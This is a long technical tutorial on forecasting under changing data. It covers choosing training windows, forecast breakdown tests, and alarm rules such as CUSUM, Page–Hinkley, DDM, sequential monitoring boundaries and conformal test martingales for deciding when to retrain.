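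That second comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the break date. Pesaran and Pick simulated series of 100 observations and compared averaging with a standard procedure that estimates the date and uses only later data. For jumps of up to 0.75 noise standard deviations, averaging had a squared error lower by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance. For a jump of one standard deviation, the standard procedure did better, because large breaks are easier to locate. They also prove that once many observations have arrived since a break, the window that starts at the break has the lowest error of all.

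They then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, in data running to November 2008. Averaging's root mean squared error was 3.2% lower than the estimated-break method's, and on a standard test averaging was significantly more accurate in 40 to 45% of the series. Its error was only about 0.2% lower than an expanding window's, and it was not significantly more accurate in any series. Weekly returns are so noisy that this test can hardly distinguish between methods that avoid very short windows.

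With exponential smoothing, the forecaster must choose how fast the weights fade. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, a factor of 0.95 beat averaging for larger breaks but lost to it for small ones, and a factor of 0.99 did the opposite.

### How drift limits accuracy

Learning theorists study how accurate any method can be when the process changes by a limited amount at each step. In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) introduced a model in which the probability of any event changes by at most γ from one observation to the next. He showed that, for examples without noise, the probability of misclassification can settle at a level of order γ^(1/2).

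With noisy examples, the error scales as γ^(1/3), where γ is the most the distribution can move per observation. The derivation resembles that of the best fixed window. Let ν be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. Fitting a model to the last r observations gives an error of order √(ν/r) from noise, and drift over the window adds an error of order at most rγ. The two errors balance when r is of order (ν/γ²)^(1/3), and the total error is then of order (νγ)^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error halves. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that this error is close to the best possible. Staying within ε of the best model in the class is possible only if the drift is at most of order ε³/ν, and drift slower than that by a logarithmic factor is enough.

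These windows are much shorter than those in the previous section because the theory is based on the worst case, in which every step goes the same way. Random steps partly cancel, so old data go out of date more slowly. In the running example, random steps with a variance of 0.0003 made the best window 100 and the excess 0.020. If steps of the same typical size, 0.017, always go up, the best window is about 18 and the excess is about 0.083.

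### Growing the window until a test fails

Like q in the fixed-window formula, γ is unknown in practice. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, noted that earlier methods generally needed the size of each change or an upper limit on it. Their method needs only the rate at which the total drift grows over time. It allows dependent data by fitting the model to widely spaced observations, which leaves most of the window unused.

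Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed the need to know γ. Their algorithm starts with r = 1 and compares the latest r observations with the latest 2r. It finds the largest difference, across all models in the class, between a model's average losses on the two samples. It compares this difference with a threshold of 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the error from noise and shrinks roughly as 1/√r. If the difference is at most 4S(r), the algorithm doubles r and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops and fits the model to the latest r observations.

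The algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the drift and never estimates it. Doubling the window reduces the noise by a known amount and adds at most as much drift error as the difference between the two samples, which the algorithm can compute from the data. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window.

For the mean forecaster, the algorithm compares two means. Suppose the level jumped from 10 to 12 forty observations ago. Apart from noise, the means of the latest 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 values are all 12, and the mean of the latest 64 is 11.25. If the forecaster allows a gap of three standard errors, which is 0.375 at r = 32, the algorithm stops there and uses 32 values, all from the new level. The constants in the proof allow a much larger gap, more than 5 at r = 32 for normal noise and a 5% chance of failure, so the window would keep growing and take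 in most of the old data. In practice the forecaster must tune the threshold, and the tuned version loses the guarantee.

Mazzetto and Upfal also assume independent observations and a known formula for the noise error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) replaces that formula with bounds computed from the data, and compares each new window with all the earlier candidates rather than only the previous one.

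Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, use a similar rule that works with any loss function. They fit a model to each window, then choose the longest window whose model does not do much worse than each shorter window's model on that shorter window's data. With squared error and a mean forecaster, the longer window's extra loss equals the squared difference between the two means. They tested the rule on nurse staffing using visits to New York City emergency departments, where it cut costs by 3 to 64% compared with several benchmarks. Using only the previous week's data had cost half as much as using data from more than six months back.

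All these rules struggle with a steady trend, because every long window is out of date and they end up choosing a short one, which gives a noisy estimate. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use no window. They rewrite the series as an overall average plus differences between neighbouring blocks at many scales, set differences below a threshold to zero, shrink the rest, and rebuild the latest level. If every difference is set to zero, the estimate is the mean of the whole series. If only the difference between the two halves remains, the estimate moves towards the mean of the newer half. This simple version matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors, and versions with smoother building blocks can represent a trend with only a few terms. The forecaster still has to know the noise level to set the threshold.

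Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, extend the theory to dependent observations and to any weighting of past data, including windows and exponential smoothing. They measure noise by the effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights. The five-window average above uses 100 observations but has an effective sample size of about 65. Their bound on the noise error holds for all candidate weightings at once, so it still applies when the forecaster chooses the weights by testing them on the same data.

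The best window also depends on the model, so Capponi, Huang and colleagues choose the window and the model's complexity together in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025). On US industry portfolios over three decades, their method's out-of-sample R² (the share of variation that the forecasts explain) was 14% higher than that of fixed-window and regime-switching methods. The 14% is a relative gain, and forecasts of stock returns usually explain only a small share of the variation.

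## Comparing live forecast error with training error

ADWIN and similar methods compare older data with newer data. Many forecasters do something simpler and compare a model's live error with its training error, then retrain when the live error looks too high. But live error is normally higher than training error even when nothing has changed.

### The gap in a stable world

A model partly fits the noise in its training window. For example, the mean of n values has a smaller squared error on those values than the true level does. If the level is constant and the noise variance is 1, the mean's expected squared error is 1 − 1/n on the training values and 1 + 1/n on live ones. At n = 5, these are 0.8 and 1.2.

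The gap between live error and training error grows with the number of parameters. For a correct linear model with p coefficients and normally distributed inputs of mean zero, the expected training error is σ²(n − p)/n, and the expected live error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), which is σ² plus the excess given earlier for fixed windows.

With 10 parameters, 50 observations and σ² = 1, the training error averages 0.80 and the live error 1.26. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) derive the difference of 0.456 exactly and split it into three parts. Fitting the coefficients to noise in the window lowers the training error by 0.2. The resulting errors in the coefficients would add 0.2 to the live error even if the new inputs matched those in the window. The remaining 0.056 arises because the new inputs differ.

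A forecaster who retrains when live error is 50% above training error would set the threshold at 1.20 here. The average live error exceeds that threshold although the model is as good as 50 observations allow. The size of this problem depends on the window:

| Window n, with 10 parameters | Training error | Live error | Live ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.11 | 4.22 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.53 | 2.29 |
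| 50 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

No single percentage works for every window, but the forecaster can correct for the gap by multiplying the training error by n(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)), which is 1.57 in the example. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations, this correction was accurate for normal inputs and nearly so for uniform ones, but the true gap was considerably larger than the correction implied when the inputs had heavy tails. A model of the wrong shape also widens the gap, because its systematic errors tend to be larger at new inputs.

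Leave-one-out error needs fewer assumptions. The forecaster predicts each value in the window from a model fitted to the others. For the mean of five values in the first section, this means dividing each residual by 1 − 1/5, which raises the squared error from 0.71 to 1.11. If the level drifts, however, leave-one-out error is too low, because it uses later values to predict earlier ones, which a live forecaster can't do.

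A flexible model can make the comparison useless. For example, a model might forecast by copying the value from the most similar past day. On the training data, the most similar day is the day itself, so the training error is zero. Even with plenty of data and nothing changing, the live squared error is about 2σ², because the copied value and the new one each contain noise with variance σ². A rule that fires when live error exceeds training error by some percentage therefore fires at every observation. A large neural network that fits its window almost perfectly causes the same problem, and a correction based on counting parameters fails when there are more parameters than observations.

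### The forecast breakdown test

Giacomini and Rossi turn the comparison into a formal test. They define the surprise loss of a forecast as its live loss minus the average training loss of the model that made it. The forecaster averages the surprise losses over N forecasts to get S̄ and computes

√N · S̄ / s

where s/√N is the standard error of S̄. If expected losses have not changed and both N and the window are large, this statistic is approximately standard normal. At the 5% level, the forecaster declares a breakdown when it exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because most forecasters don't mind smaller errors than expected. An investor might, since more accurate forecasts would have justified taking more risk, and could use a two-sided version.

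The standard error must allow for correlation between successive losses and for the training losses that the surprise losses share. When the forecaster fits and evaluates the model with the same loss, and the losses have a stable variance and correlation, s² is the variance of the live losses (including the effect of their correlation) times a factor that depends on how the forecaster refits:

- For a fixed model, the factor is 1 + N/n, because every surprise loss subtracts the same noisy training average.
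- For an expanding window, it is 1.
- For a sliding window, it is 1 − (N/n)²/3 if N is less than n, and 2n/(3N) otherwise. Most live losses later enter the training averages with a minus sign, so much of their noise cancels.

This smaller standard error makes the sliding-window test especially sensitive to the ordinary gap between live and training error. With 10 parameters, a window of 50 and 100 forecasts, the average surprise loss is 0.456 when the process is stable, and the test statistic is about 4.4. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of the overfitting, which for a linear model with a fixed or sliding window is 2σ²p/n, or 0.4 here. That leaves 0.056 and lowers the statistic to about 0.5. The correction is equivalent to penalising the training error for extra parameters with Akaike's information criterion.

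In their simulations, the correction matters even for a small model. With one input and a constant, a sliding window of 50 observations, and 150 forecasts, the uncorrected test falsely detected a breakdown in 49% of stable series, compared with 7% for the corrected test. In another simulation, which used the actual history of US unemployment as the input, a test for changing parameters wrongly found instability every time, while the corrected breakdown test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% in most designs.

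These rates apply to a single test after N forecasts. Repeating the test after every observation produces many more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs different thresholds.

### How refitting hides a change

The three schemes also differ in what they can detect. Suppose the level jumps by 2, the window is 20 and the forecaster refits the mean after every observation. The live error falls as new values enter the window, but the training error rises because the window now contains two levels:

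| New values in the window | Live error | Training error | Surprise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05 | 0.95 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 1.30 | 1.70 | −0.40 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Halfway through the window, the live error is about twice its normal size, but the surprise loss is back to normal. It averages 0.87 over the first 20 forecasts after the jump, compared with 4.10 for a fixed model.

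Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend using a fixed model to detect changes, even though refitting usually gives better forecasts. A forecaster can monitor a frozen copy of the model while using a refitted one to make forecasts. The frozen copy must be fitted to data from a stable period, or its training error will already be too high.

Refitting causes more trouble in models that use the series' last value as an input. After a large jump, least squares overestimates how strongly each value depends on the one before, and the refitted model comes close to predicting that the last value will repeat. Its errors are then large only around the jump, which looks like an outlier. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, some tests became less likely to detect a break as the break grew.

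The date that separates training from live data also matters, because a forecaster doesn't know when the break happened. Perron and Yamamoto try a range of training lengths, test for a change in the average of the live losses that follow each one, and take the largest statistic. With a fixed model, the power of this version of the test kept rising as breaks grew.

Averaging over a long period can hide a brief failure. If ten of 100 forecasts have a squared error 1.0 higher than normal, the overall average rises by only 0.1. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, gives the example of a method that works well until 2007, fails until 2012 and then recovers. His tests compare average surprise losses over short blocks and use the largest deviation, which gives them more power to detect short failures and failures near the end of the record.

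### Inflation forecasts from the Phillips curve

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to a Phillips curve that predicts changes in US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. They used a sliding window of 60 quarters and the data available to policymakers at the time. They found strong evidence of a breakdown at a horizon of twelve months, where the p-value (the probability of a statistic at least this large if nothing had changed) was 0.002 or less for every choice of lags. At three months, four of five versions showed no evidence of a breakdown.

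Revised data, which go back to 1948, instead showed evidence of a breakdown at one month but not at three or twelve. These p-values come from the statistic without the overfitting correction. In the simulations with a sliding window of 50 and 50 forecasts, using that statistic produced false alarms in 14% of stable series, so the weaker results are somewhat doubtful. Overfitting is less likely to explain p-values of 0.002.

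Giacomini and Rossi regressed the surprise losses on earlier inflation volatility and on estimates of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates, to find what preceded the breakdowns. Both helped predict the losses at some horizons. Surprise losses were significantly positive while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under his successor, Alan Greenspan. Surprise losses also tended to be larger when past inflation volatility was lower. Part of that link is probably mechanical, because the paper measured volatility over 241 months, the same length as the training window, and a calm window also produces a low training error.

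### Baselines for a threshold

Training error is only one possible baseline for live error. The table compares four baselines for a stable process, with 10 parameters, a window of 50 observations and noise variance σ² = 1. The true expected live error in this case is 1.26. The last column shows how much each baseline typically varies by chance.

| Baseline | Expected value | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|
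| Training error | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Held-out block: fit on the oldest 40, test on the latest 10 | 1.34 | 0.6 |
| Last 200 live errors, refitting after each observation | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| First 10 live errors after the last retraining | 1.26 | 0.6 |

Overfitting does not lower the error on a held-out block, but that error is slightly too high because the model being tested is fitted to only 40 of the window's 50 observations. If the forecaster then refits on all 50, the baseline comes from a model no longer in use. If the forecaster also used the block to choose the window length, the block's error is too low. Each refit uses a new block, so the threshold can change a lot by chance. If the data had already begun to change within the block, the baseline includes that change and may hide it.

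The errors of past rolling forecasts are the best default baseline for live error. Each comes from a model fitted to the same amount of data and tested on a value it had not seen, so the baseline includes the usual error from estimation, drift and staleness. A single refit hardly changes the baseline, but it also adjusts slowly. If the noise variance rises permanently, 200 older errors will keep the baseline too low for a long time. A change of model also makes the old errors irrelevant, so the forecaster must run the new model over past data to produce comparable ones.

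Errors from just after a retraining measure the current model, so they can serve as a baseline for how its accuracy changes as it ages. But the baseline restarts at each refit, and a forecaster who refits often never collects enough errors for it. At horizon h, no errors are available for the first h steps after a refit. If the refit comes soon after a break, the window still contains data from before the break, so the first errors are high and later ones look normal by comparison.

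Slow drift takes many forecasts to detect, even with a perfect baseline. If each drift step has variance 0.0003, freezing a model for 100 observations adds 0.03 to its expected squared error. Detecting a constant rise of that size with 80% probability, at the 5% level, takes about 14,000 forecasts, because a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

### What a rise in error can mean

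Rossi's example in the first section showed that a stronger relationship, more variable inputs and noisier data can each raise the average error by the same amount. The forecaster has to look at the individual errors to tell these causes apart.

**A changed relationship** tends to make the errors lean to one side or vary with an input. For example, the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters both predicted too little inflation from 1970 to 1980, then too much for two decades. A test on signed errors detects such patterns far sooner than one on squared errors. If the level moves 0.3 away from a frozen forecast, the average squared error rises by only 0.09, and a test on it needs about 1,600 forecasts for an 80% chance of detection. A test of whether the average signed error is zero needs about 90. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, their test was also less likely than a test for bias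 to detect a lasting change in the mean. Retraining fixes the problem once the window holds enough new data, unless the model lacks an input that it now needs.

**Unfamiliar inputs**, meaning those outside the range of the training data, cause large errors while errors on familiar inputs stay normal. In a regression on one input with mean zero and variance 1, fitted to 50 observations, the error in the slope adds about x²/50 to the squared error at input x. That is 0.02 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 5, even though the relationship is the same. Retraining helps only once the window contains such inputs. If a straight line is the wrong shape, refitting may improve forecasts in the new range and worsen them in the old one.

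Higher noise variance makes errors larger in both directions, without any pattern, and retraining does not fix this. Refitting on a short window of noisy data can make forecasts worse, because the extra error from estimating the model grows in proportion to the noise variance. Casini notes that a forecaster in a more variable period might keep the model and lengthen the window.

**Bad data** often appear as a few enormous errors or a sudden change of scale, as when a supplier starts reporting sales in thousands. Retraining on them makes the problem worse. If someone types 100 instead of 10, the mean of a 20-value window is 4.5 too high, and the mistake stays in the window for 20 observations. The forecaster should check the record and correct or remove the bad value before deciding whether to refit.

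A direct check is to fit a new model to recent data and compare it with the old one on later observations. Both models' errors include the same noise, so much of it cancels in the comparison. If the new model has the correct level and the old one is off by 0.3, about 275 forecasts are enough for the same 80% chance of detection. The comparison takes longer when the new model has errors of its own, as it will in practice, but it directly measures whether replacing the old model would help.

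### Squared, absolute and scaled errors

Squared error suits a model that forecasts the mean, and the overfitting correction above applies only to squared error. But squared error gives outliers great weight. If one error among 20 is five standard deviations, it raises the average squared error from 1.0 to 2.2. The average absolute error rises only from 0.8 to 1.0, so one strange day is less likely to push it past a threshold.

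With normal noise, absolute error needs about 14% more forecasts than squared error to detect the same small rise in noise variance. It also favours forecasts of the median over forecasts of the mean, which matters for skewed series such as sales with occasional very large orders. A forecaster who fits with one loss and monitors with another should use Giacomini and Rossi's more general standard error, which can include the effect of parameter estimation.

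When the size of errors changes with the season or the level of the series, the forecaster can divide each error by a measure of scale. That measure should not come from the model's own recent errors, because an outdated model's larger errors would raise the scale and mask the problem. One alternative is to divide the model's average squared error by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. If the series has a constant level plus independent noise with variance σ², a frozen mean fitted to a long window has an average squared error of about σ² and the naive forecast has one of 2σ², so the ratio is about 0.5. Doubling the noise variance doubles both errors and leaves the ratio unchanged. If the level jumps by two noise standard deviations, the frozen mean's error rises to about 5σ², but the jump affects only one naive forecast, so the ratio soon rises to about 2.5.

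## Setting alarm thresholds on a stream of errors

After setting a baseline for normal errors, the forecaster has to choose how large a departure from it should trigger retraining. The simplest method sets a limit on each new error, for example three standard deviations in either direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an up-to-date model's error exceeds this limit with probability 0.0027 at each step, which gives a false alarm about once every 370 observations. A limit of two standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every 22 observations.

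These figures are average run lengths, and individual runs vary widely around them. Under the three-standard-deviation limit, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations is 24%, and half of all false alarms arrive within 257. With the same limit, a retailer who forecasts 1,000 products every day would get two or three false alarms a day. Raising the limit to about 4.15 standard deviations would cut that to one a month, but the trigger would then need 63 observations on average, up from six, to catch a jump of two standard deviations.

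Forecast errors often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so very large errors are more common. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a standard model of such errors. When it is scaled to the same variance as the normal, errors exceed three standard deviations about once in 72 observations. The breach rate at two standard deviations changes little, at about once in 25, because a heavy-tailed distribution also has more small errors. To restore a run length of 370, the forecaster would have to widen the limit to about 5.3 standard deviations. Setting the limit from past live errors avoids assuming a distribution, but an error that occurs once in 370 observations will often be missing from a record of 200.

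A limit on single errors is also slow to catch small changes. If the level jumps by one noise standard deviation, the trigger fires after about 44 observations on average, because each error will very likely stay inside the limit. The errors after the jump tend to fall on the same side, but the rule tests each one separately.

### Adding up small errors

The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the errors. Let z_t be the forecast error, true value minus forecast, divided by its standard deviation. The forecaster keeps one sum for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low:

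C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_{t−1} + z_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_{t−1} − z_t − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the trigger fires when either exceeds a limit h. The constant k is called the allowance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a plain sum would not work because even pure noise makes it wander further from zero over time. Subtracting k pulls the sum down at every step, so only a lasting shift larger than k can keep pushing it up. Resetting to zero discards old evidence that the model was fine, which would otherwise offset the first signs of a change.

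In the running example, the forecast was 10.0 and the true value was 12.1. Suppose the forecaster keeps the forecast at 10.0 and uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The table shows how the upper sum changes if the miss was chance and if the level had jumped to 12.

| Observation | Value if the level is still 10 | C⁺ | Value if the level is now 12 | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
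| 3 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 0 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

The sum returns to zero within three observations of a large error caused by noise. It exceeds 5 at the fourth observation after the jump, even though no single error reaches three standard deviations.

The sum also gives a rough date for the change, which is the first observation after the sum was last at zero. Here that is observation 1, and the mean of the four values since then, 11.9, estimates the new level. Chance errors can make the estimated date too early. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of 15 values with a standard deviation of 5, whose mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth. CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth value, but chance errors had kept the sum above zero since the second. The estimated date is therefore six observations too early, and the estimated new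 mean, 55.2, is too low. A forecaster who starts the next training window at the estimated date would include some data from before the change.

The same chapter gives the average run lengths of several rules for independent normal errors. EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) smooths the errors with a weight of 0.2 on the newest one and raises an alarm when the smoothed value goes outside its limits. The head start sets both sums to h/2 initially instead of zero.

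| Shift, in standard deviations | Single error, limit 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM with head start | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter of the time the single-error limit takes, with fewer false alarms. The single-error limit is faster only for very large shifts, so some practitioners run both charts, which at worst shortens the average time between false alarms to about 206 observations. The head start is useful just after retraining because it makes the trigger fire again sooner if the problem remains, with only a small increase in false alarms.

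### Choosing the allowance and the limit

The best allowance is half the shift that the forecaster wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Bourazas cites a proof that, for that size of shift, no other chart with the same false alarm run length detects the change faster. The limit h then sets the number of false alarms, and an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund connects them. For one of the two sums, the average run length is about

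(e^{2kb} − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

Replacing k by k − δ in the formula gives the delay after a shift of δ standard deviations. With both sums running, the false alarm rates add, so the run length between false alarms halves. For k = 0.5 and h = 5 this gives 469, close to the 465 in the table.

Because the run length grows exponentially with h, raising h can prevent many false alarms while adding little delay. In the tables that Bourazas reproduces, raising h from 2.85 to 5.07 lengthens the run of one sum from 100 to 1,000. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum climbs by about 0.5 per observation, so cutting false alarms tenfold delays detection by only four or five observations.

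All of these numbers are for a forecaster that knows the level and the noise variance. A mean fitted to 20 observations is typically off by 0.22 noise standard deviations, and if it stays frozen, every later error is biased by that amount. Siegmund's formula then gives a false alarm about every 165 observations instead of every 465. With 100 training observations, the typical offset is 0.1 and a false alarm comes about every 350. Slow drift affects the chart in the same way as a poor estimate. At q = 0.0003, the level typically takes about 170 observations to move by 0.22, so an alarm at that point may reflect drift, estimation error or chance.

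A rise in noise variance can also set off the chart. Bourazas gives the example of an upper sum with a false alarm run length of 200. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles while their mean stays at zero, the chart raises an alarm after about 15 observations on average. The forecaster should therefore check the direction of the recent errors before refitting.

### Page–Hinkley and DDM

Two other triggers are common in research on concept drift, and Gama and colleagues describe both. The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM without a known target. It compares each value x_t, such as an error or a squared error, with the running mean x̄_t of all values so far:

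m_t = m_{t−1} + x_t − x̄_t − k

The trigger fires when m_t exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold λ. Measuring the rise from the lowest point is equivalent to resetting the sum to zero, so Page–Hinkley would be identical to CUSUM if it used a known mean in place of x̄_t. With a running mean, the forecaster doesn't have to supply a baseline, but the mean gradually moves toward the new error level after a change. If the errors shift by one standard deviation after 100 stable observations, the running mean has moved by only 0.09 standard deviations ten observations later. If the shift comes after only 10 stable observations, the mean has moved by 0.5 in the same time, and with k = 0.5 the sum stops rising on average. Page–Hinkley therefore needs a stable period before it can detect small shifts.

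The drift detection method, or DDM, works on a record of right and wrong answers. A forecaster can use it by counting an error as wrong when the true value falls outside the published range. After i observations, let p_i be the share of wrong answers and s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i) its standard error. DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and defines two levels:

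- a warning when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- a drift when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

After a warning, DDM starts storing observations. If it then detects a drift, it trains a new model on them, so the new window starts at the warning. If the errors instead fall back below the warning level, it discards the stored observations.

Suppose the error rate is 20% over 400 observations and then doubles to 40%. The warning level is 24% and the drift level 26%. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, the warning comes after about 45 more observations and the drift signal after about 103. If the change comes after 4,000 stable observations instead, reaching the drift level takes about 270, because p_i, the running error rate, averages over the whole history and so responds more slowly to new errors. A CUSUM would not slow down like this, because it keeps resetting.

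Gama and colleagues associate DDM's warning and drift levels with 95% and 99% confidence. Those percentages apply to a single comparison at a time fixed in advance. DDM compares the current error level at every step with the lowest so far, which may be low partly by chance, so it raises more false alarms over a long stream than you would expect from those percentages.

### Errors that are correlated

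If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of an average over many errors is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be for independent errors. Runs of errors on the same side of the mean then occur by chance, and CUSUM signals a shift that hasn't happened. Bourazas reports that a correlation of 0.5 shortens the false alarm run length from 200 to 38. A correlation of −0.5 lengthens it to 743 and makes the chart slow to react.

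The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to errors from a stable period and chart its residuals. These are roughly independent, so the tables apply again, but detection is slower. With a correlation of 0.5, the model predicts half of each error from the previous one. After a shift of one standard deviation, it soon predicts half of the shift too, leaving a shift of about 0.58 residual standard deviations. CUSUM then takes a little under 30 observations to detect the shift instead of 10. Correlated errors are partly predictable, so for one-step forecasts it may be better to add the last error or the last value to the forecaster's inputs, which removes the correlation and also improves the forecasts.

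Forecasts several steps ahead have correlated errors even when the model is as good as possible. For a random walk observed without noise, the best forecast is the last value. Its error at horizon h is the sum of the next h random steps, and two successive forecasts share h − 1 of those steps. The variance of an average error is therefore about h times larger than it would be if the errors were independent. At a horizon of 28 days, 280 daily forecasts provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The forecaster can chart every 28th forecast, which wastes data, or chart one-step errors from the same model, which are roughly uncorrelated and available after a day. One-step errors will miss a fault that shows only at long horizons, such as a wrong trend.

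### Testing again and again

If a forecaster replaces the chart with an ordinary significance test and repeats it after each observation, a false alarm becomes almost certain over time, even with a perfect model. Each test is another chance to reject wrongly. For example, the forecaster might test at the 5% level whether the average error since the last refit differs from zero. For normal errors and a perfect model, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 19% after ten observations, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

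Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated testing on streams of zeros and ones, using a test designed to raise false alarms at most 10% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed within 10% when the test was run once, but soon exceeded it when the test was run after every observation. Dividing a total false-alarm rate, such as 5%, among all the tests keeps the overall rate within that limit. However, it makes the tests more conservative than necessary, because successive tests use nearly the same data. If the ith test's share of the 5% is proportional to 1/i², the hundredth test raises an alarm only when the average is at least 4.7 standard errors from zero.

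The alternative is a threshold designed for continuous checking. Such a threshold can guarantee either a finite average run length (the expected time to a false alarm) or a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that no trigger can guarantee both. A rule with a finite average run length, such as CUSUM, will eventually raise a false alarm on any stable stream. A rule that limits the probability of a false alarm will never fire on some stable streams, so its average run length is infinite. The limit on probability suits a forecaster for whom each retraining is expensive and needs approval, while a finite run length suits one who can tolerate an occasional needless refit.

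### A boundary that grows

In 1996 the econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a monitoring test of the kind that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The forecaster fits a model to m stable observations, adds up the forecast errors that follow, and fires when the sum leaves a boundary that widens over time. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) gives a later and simpler boundary. After j monitored observations, for errors with standard deviation σ, it is

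cσ · √m · (1 + j/m) · (j/(j + m))^γ

The term 1 + j/m allows for noise in the new errors and for the error in the fitted model, which affects every forecast. The constant γ, between 0 and ½, lowers the boundary early on, so a larger γ speeds up the detection of early changes. The constant c sets the probability of a false alarm. For γ = 0 and a false-alarm probability of 5%, c is about 2.24.

Suppose m = 100 and σ = 1. The boundary starts at 22.4. If the level jumps by 1 when monitoring starts, the sum grows by about 1 per observation and crosses the boundary after about 29 observations. If the jump comes after 900 stable observations, the boundary has reached 224 and the sum takes about 290 observations to cross it. CUSUM would detect either jump after about 10 observations, but it would probably raise a false alarm or two during the 900 stable ones.

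The guarantee holds only in the limit. In *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020), the false alarm probability approaches the chosen value as the training sample grows. The guarantee also requires a stable training period, a model of the right form and a good estimate of the noise variance that includes the effect of any correlation. Some versions, called closed-end tests, stop after a planned number of observations, so they need to guard against false alarms only up to that point.

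Much of the later work tries to shorten the delay in detecting late changes. One approach uses Page's idea and includes only the errors since the most suspicious past date. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) describes related methods that compare the training average with the average of a moving window, choosing the window that makes the gap largest. Kirch and Stoehr (2019), in *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics*, replace the sum with a version of the Wilcoxon test, which uses the order of the values instead of their size, so one huge error counts for little more than a large one. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*, detect any change in the distribution, and one of their procedures adds sufficiently old monitoring data to the baseline. A longer baseline reduces the error in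 the comparison, but some of the added data may come from after a change.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested whether such an alarm improves forecasts. They note that ordinary break tests hold back the last 5 to 15% of the sample, so they cannot find very recent breaks. Their forecaster used all the data until the monitoring test fired, waited for enough new observations to fit a second model, and then gradually shifted weight from the old model to the new one. On simulated series and many British and American economic series, monitoring improved the forecasts only a little, and they preferred methods that need no alarm, such as averaging over windows. However, their forecaster assumed that the break happened when the alarm fired, so it discarded the post-break data that had triggered the alarm.

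### Betting against a stable stream

The boundary test relies on a large training sample and a model of the right form. Conformal test martingales need neither. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a model needs retraining. The method has two steps:

1. Give each observation a score, such as the forecast error, and compute the share p of all scores so far that are lower than the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the values of p are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
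2. Bet against that uniformity with an imaginary capital that starts at 1. A bet on high scores multiplies the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5), a bet on low scores multiplies it by 1 − (p − 0.5), and no bet leaves it alone. The capital starts evenly divided among the three, and at each step 1% of it is shared out again.

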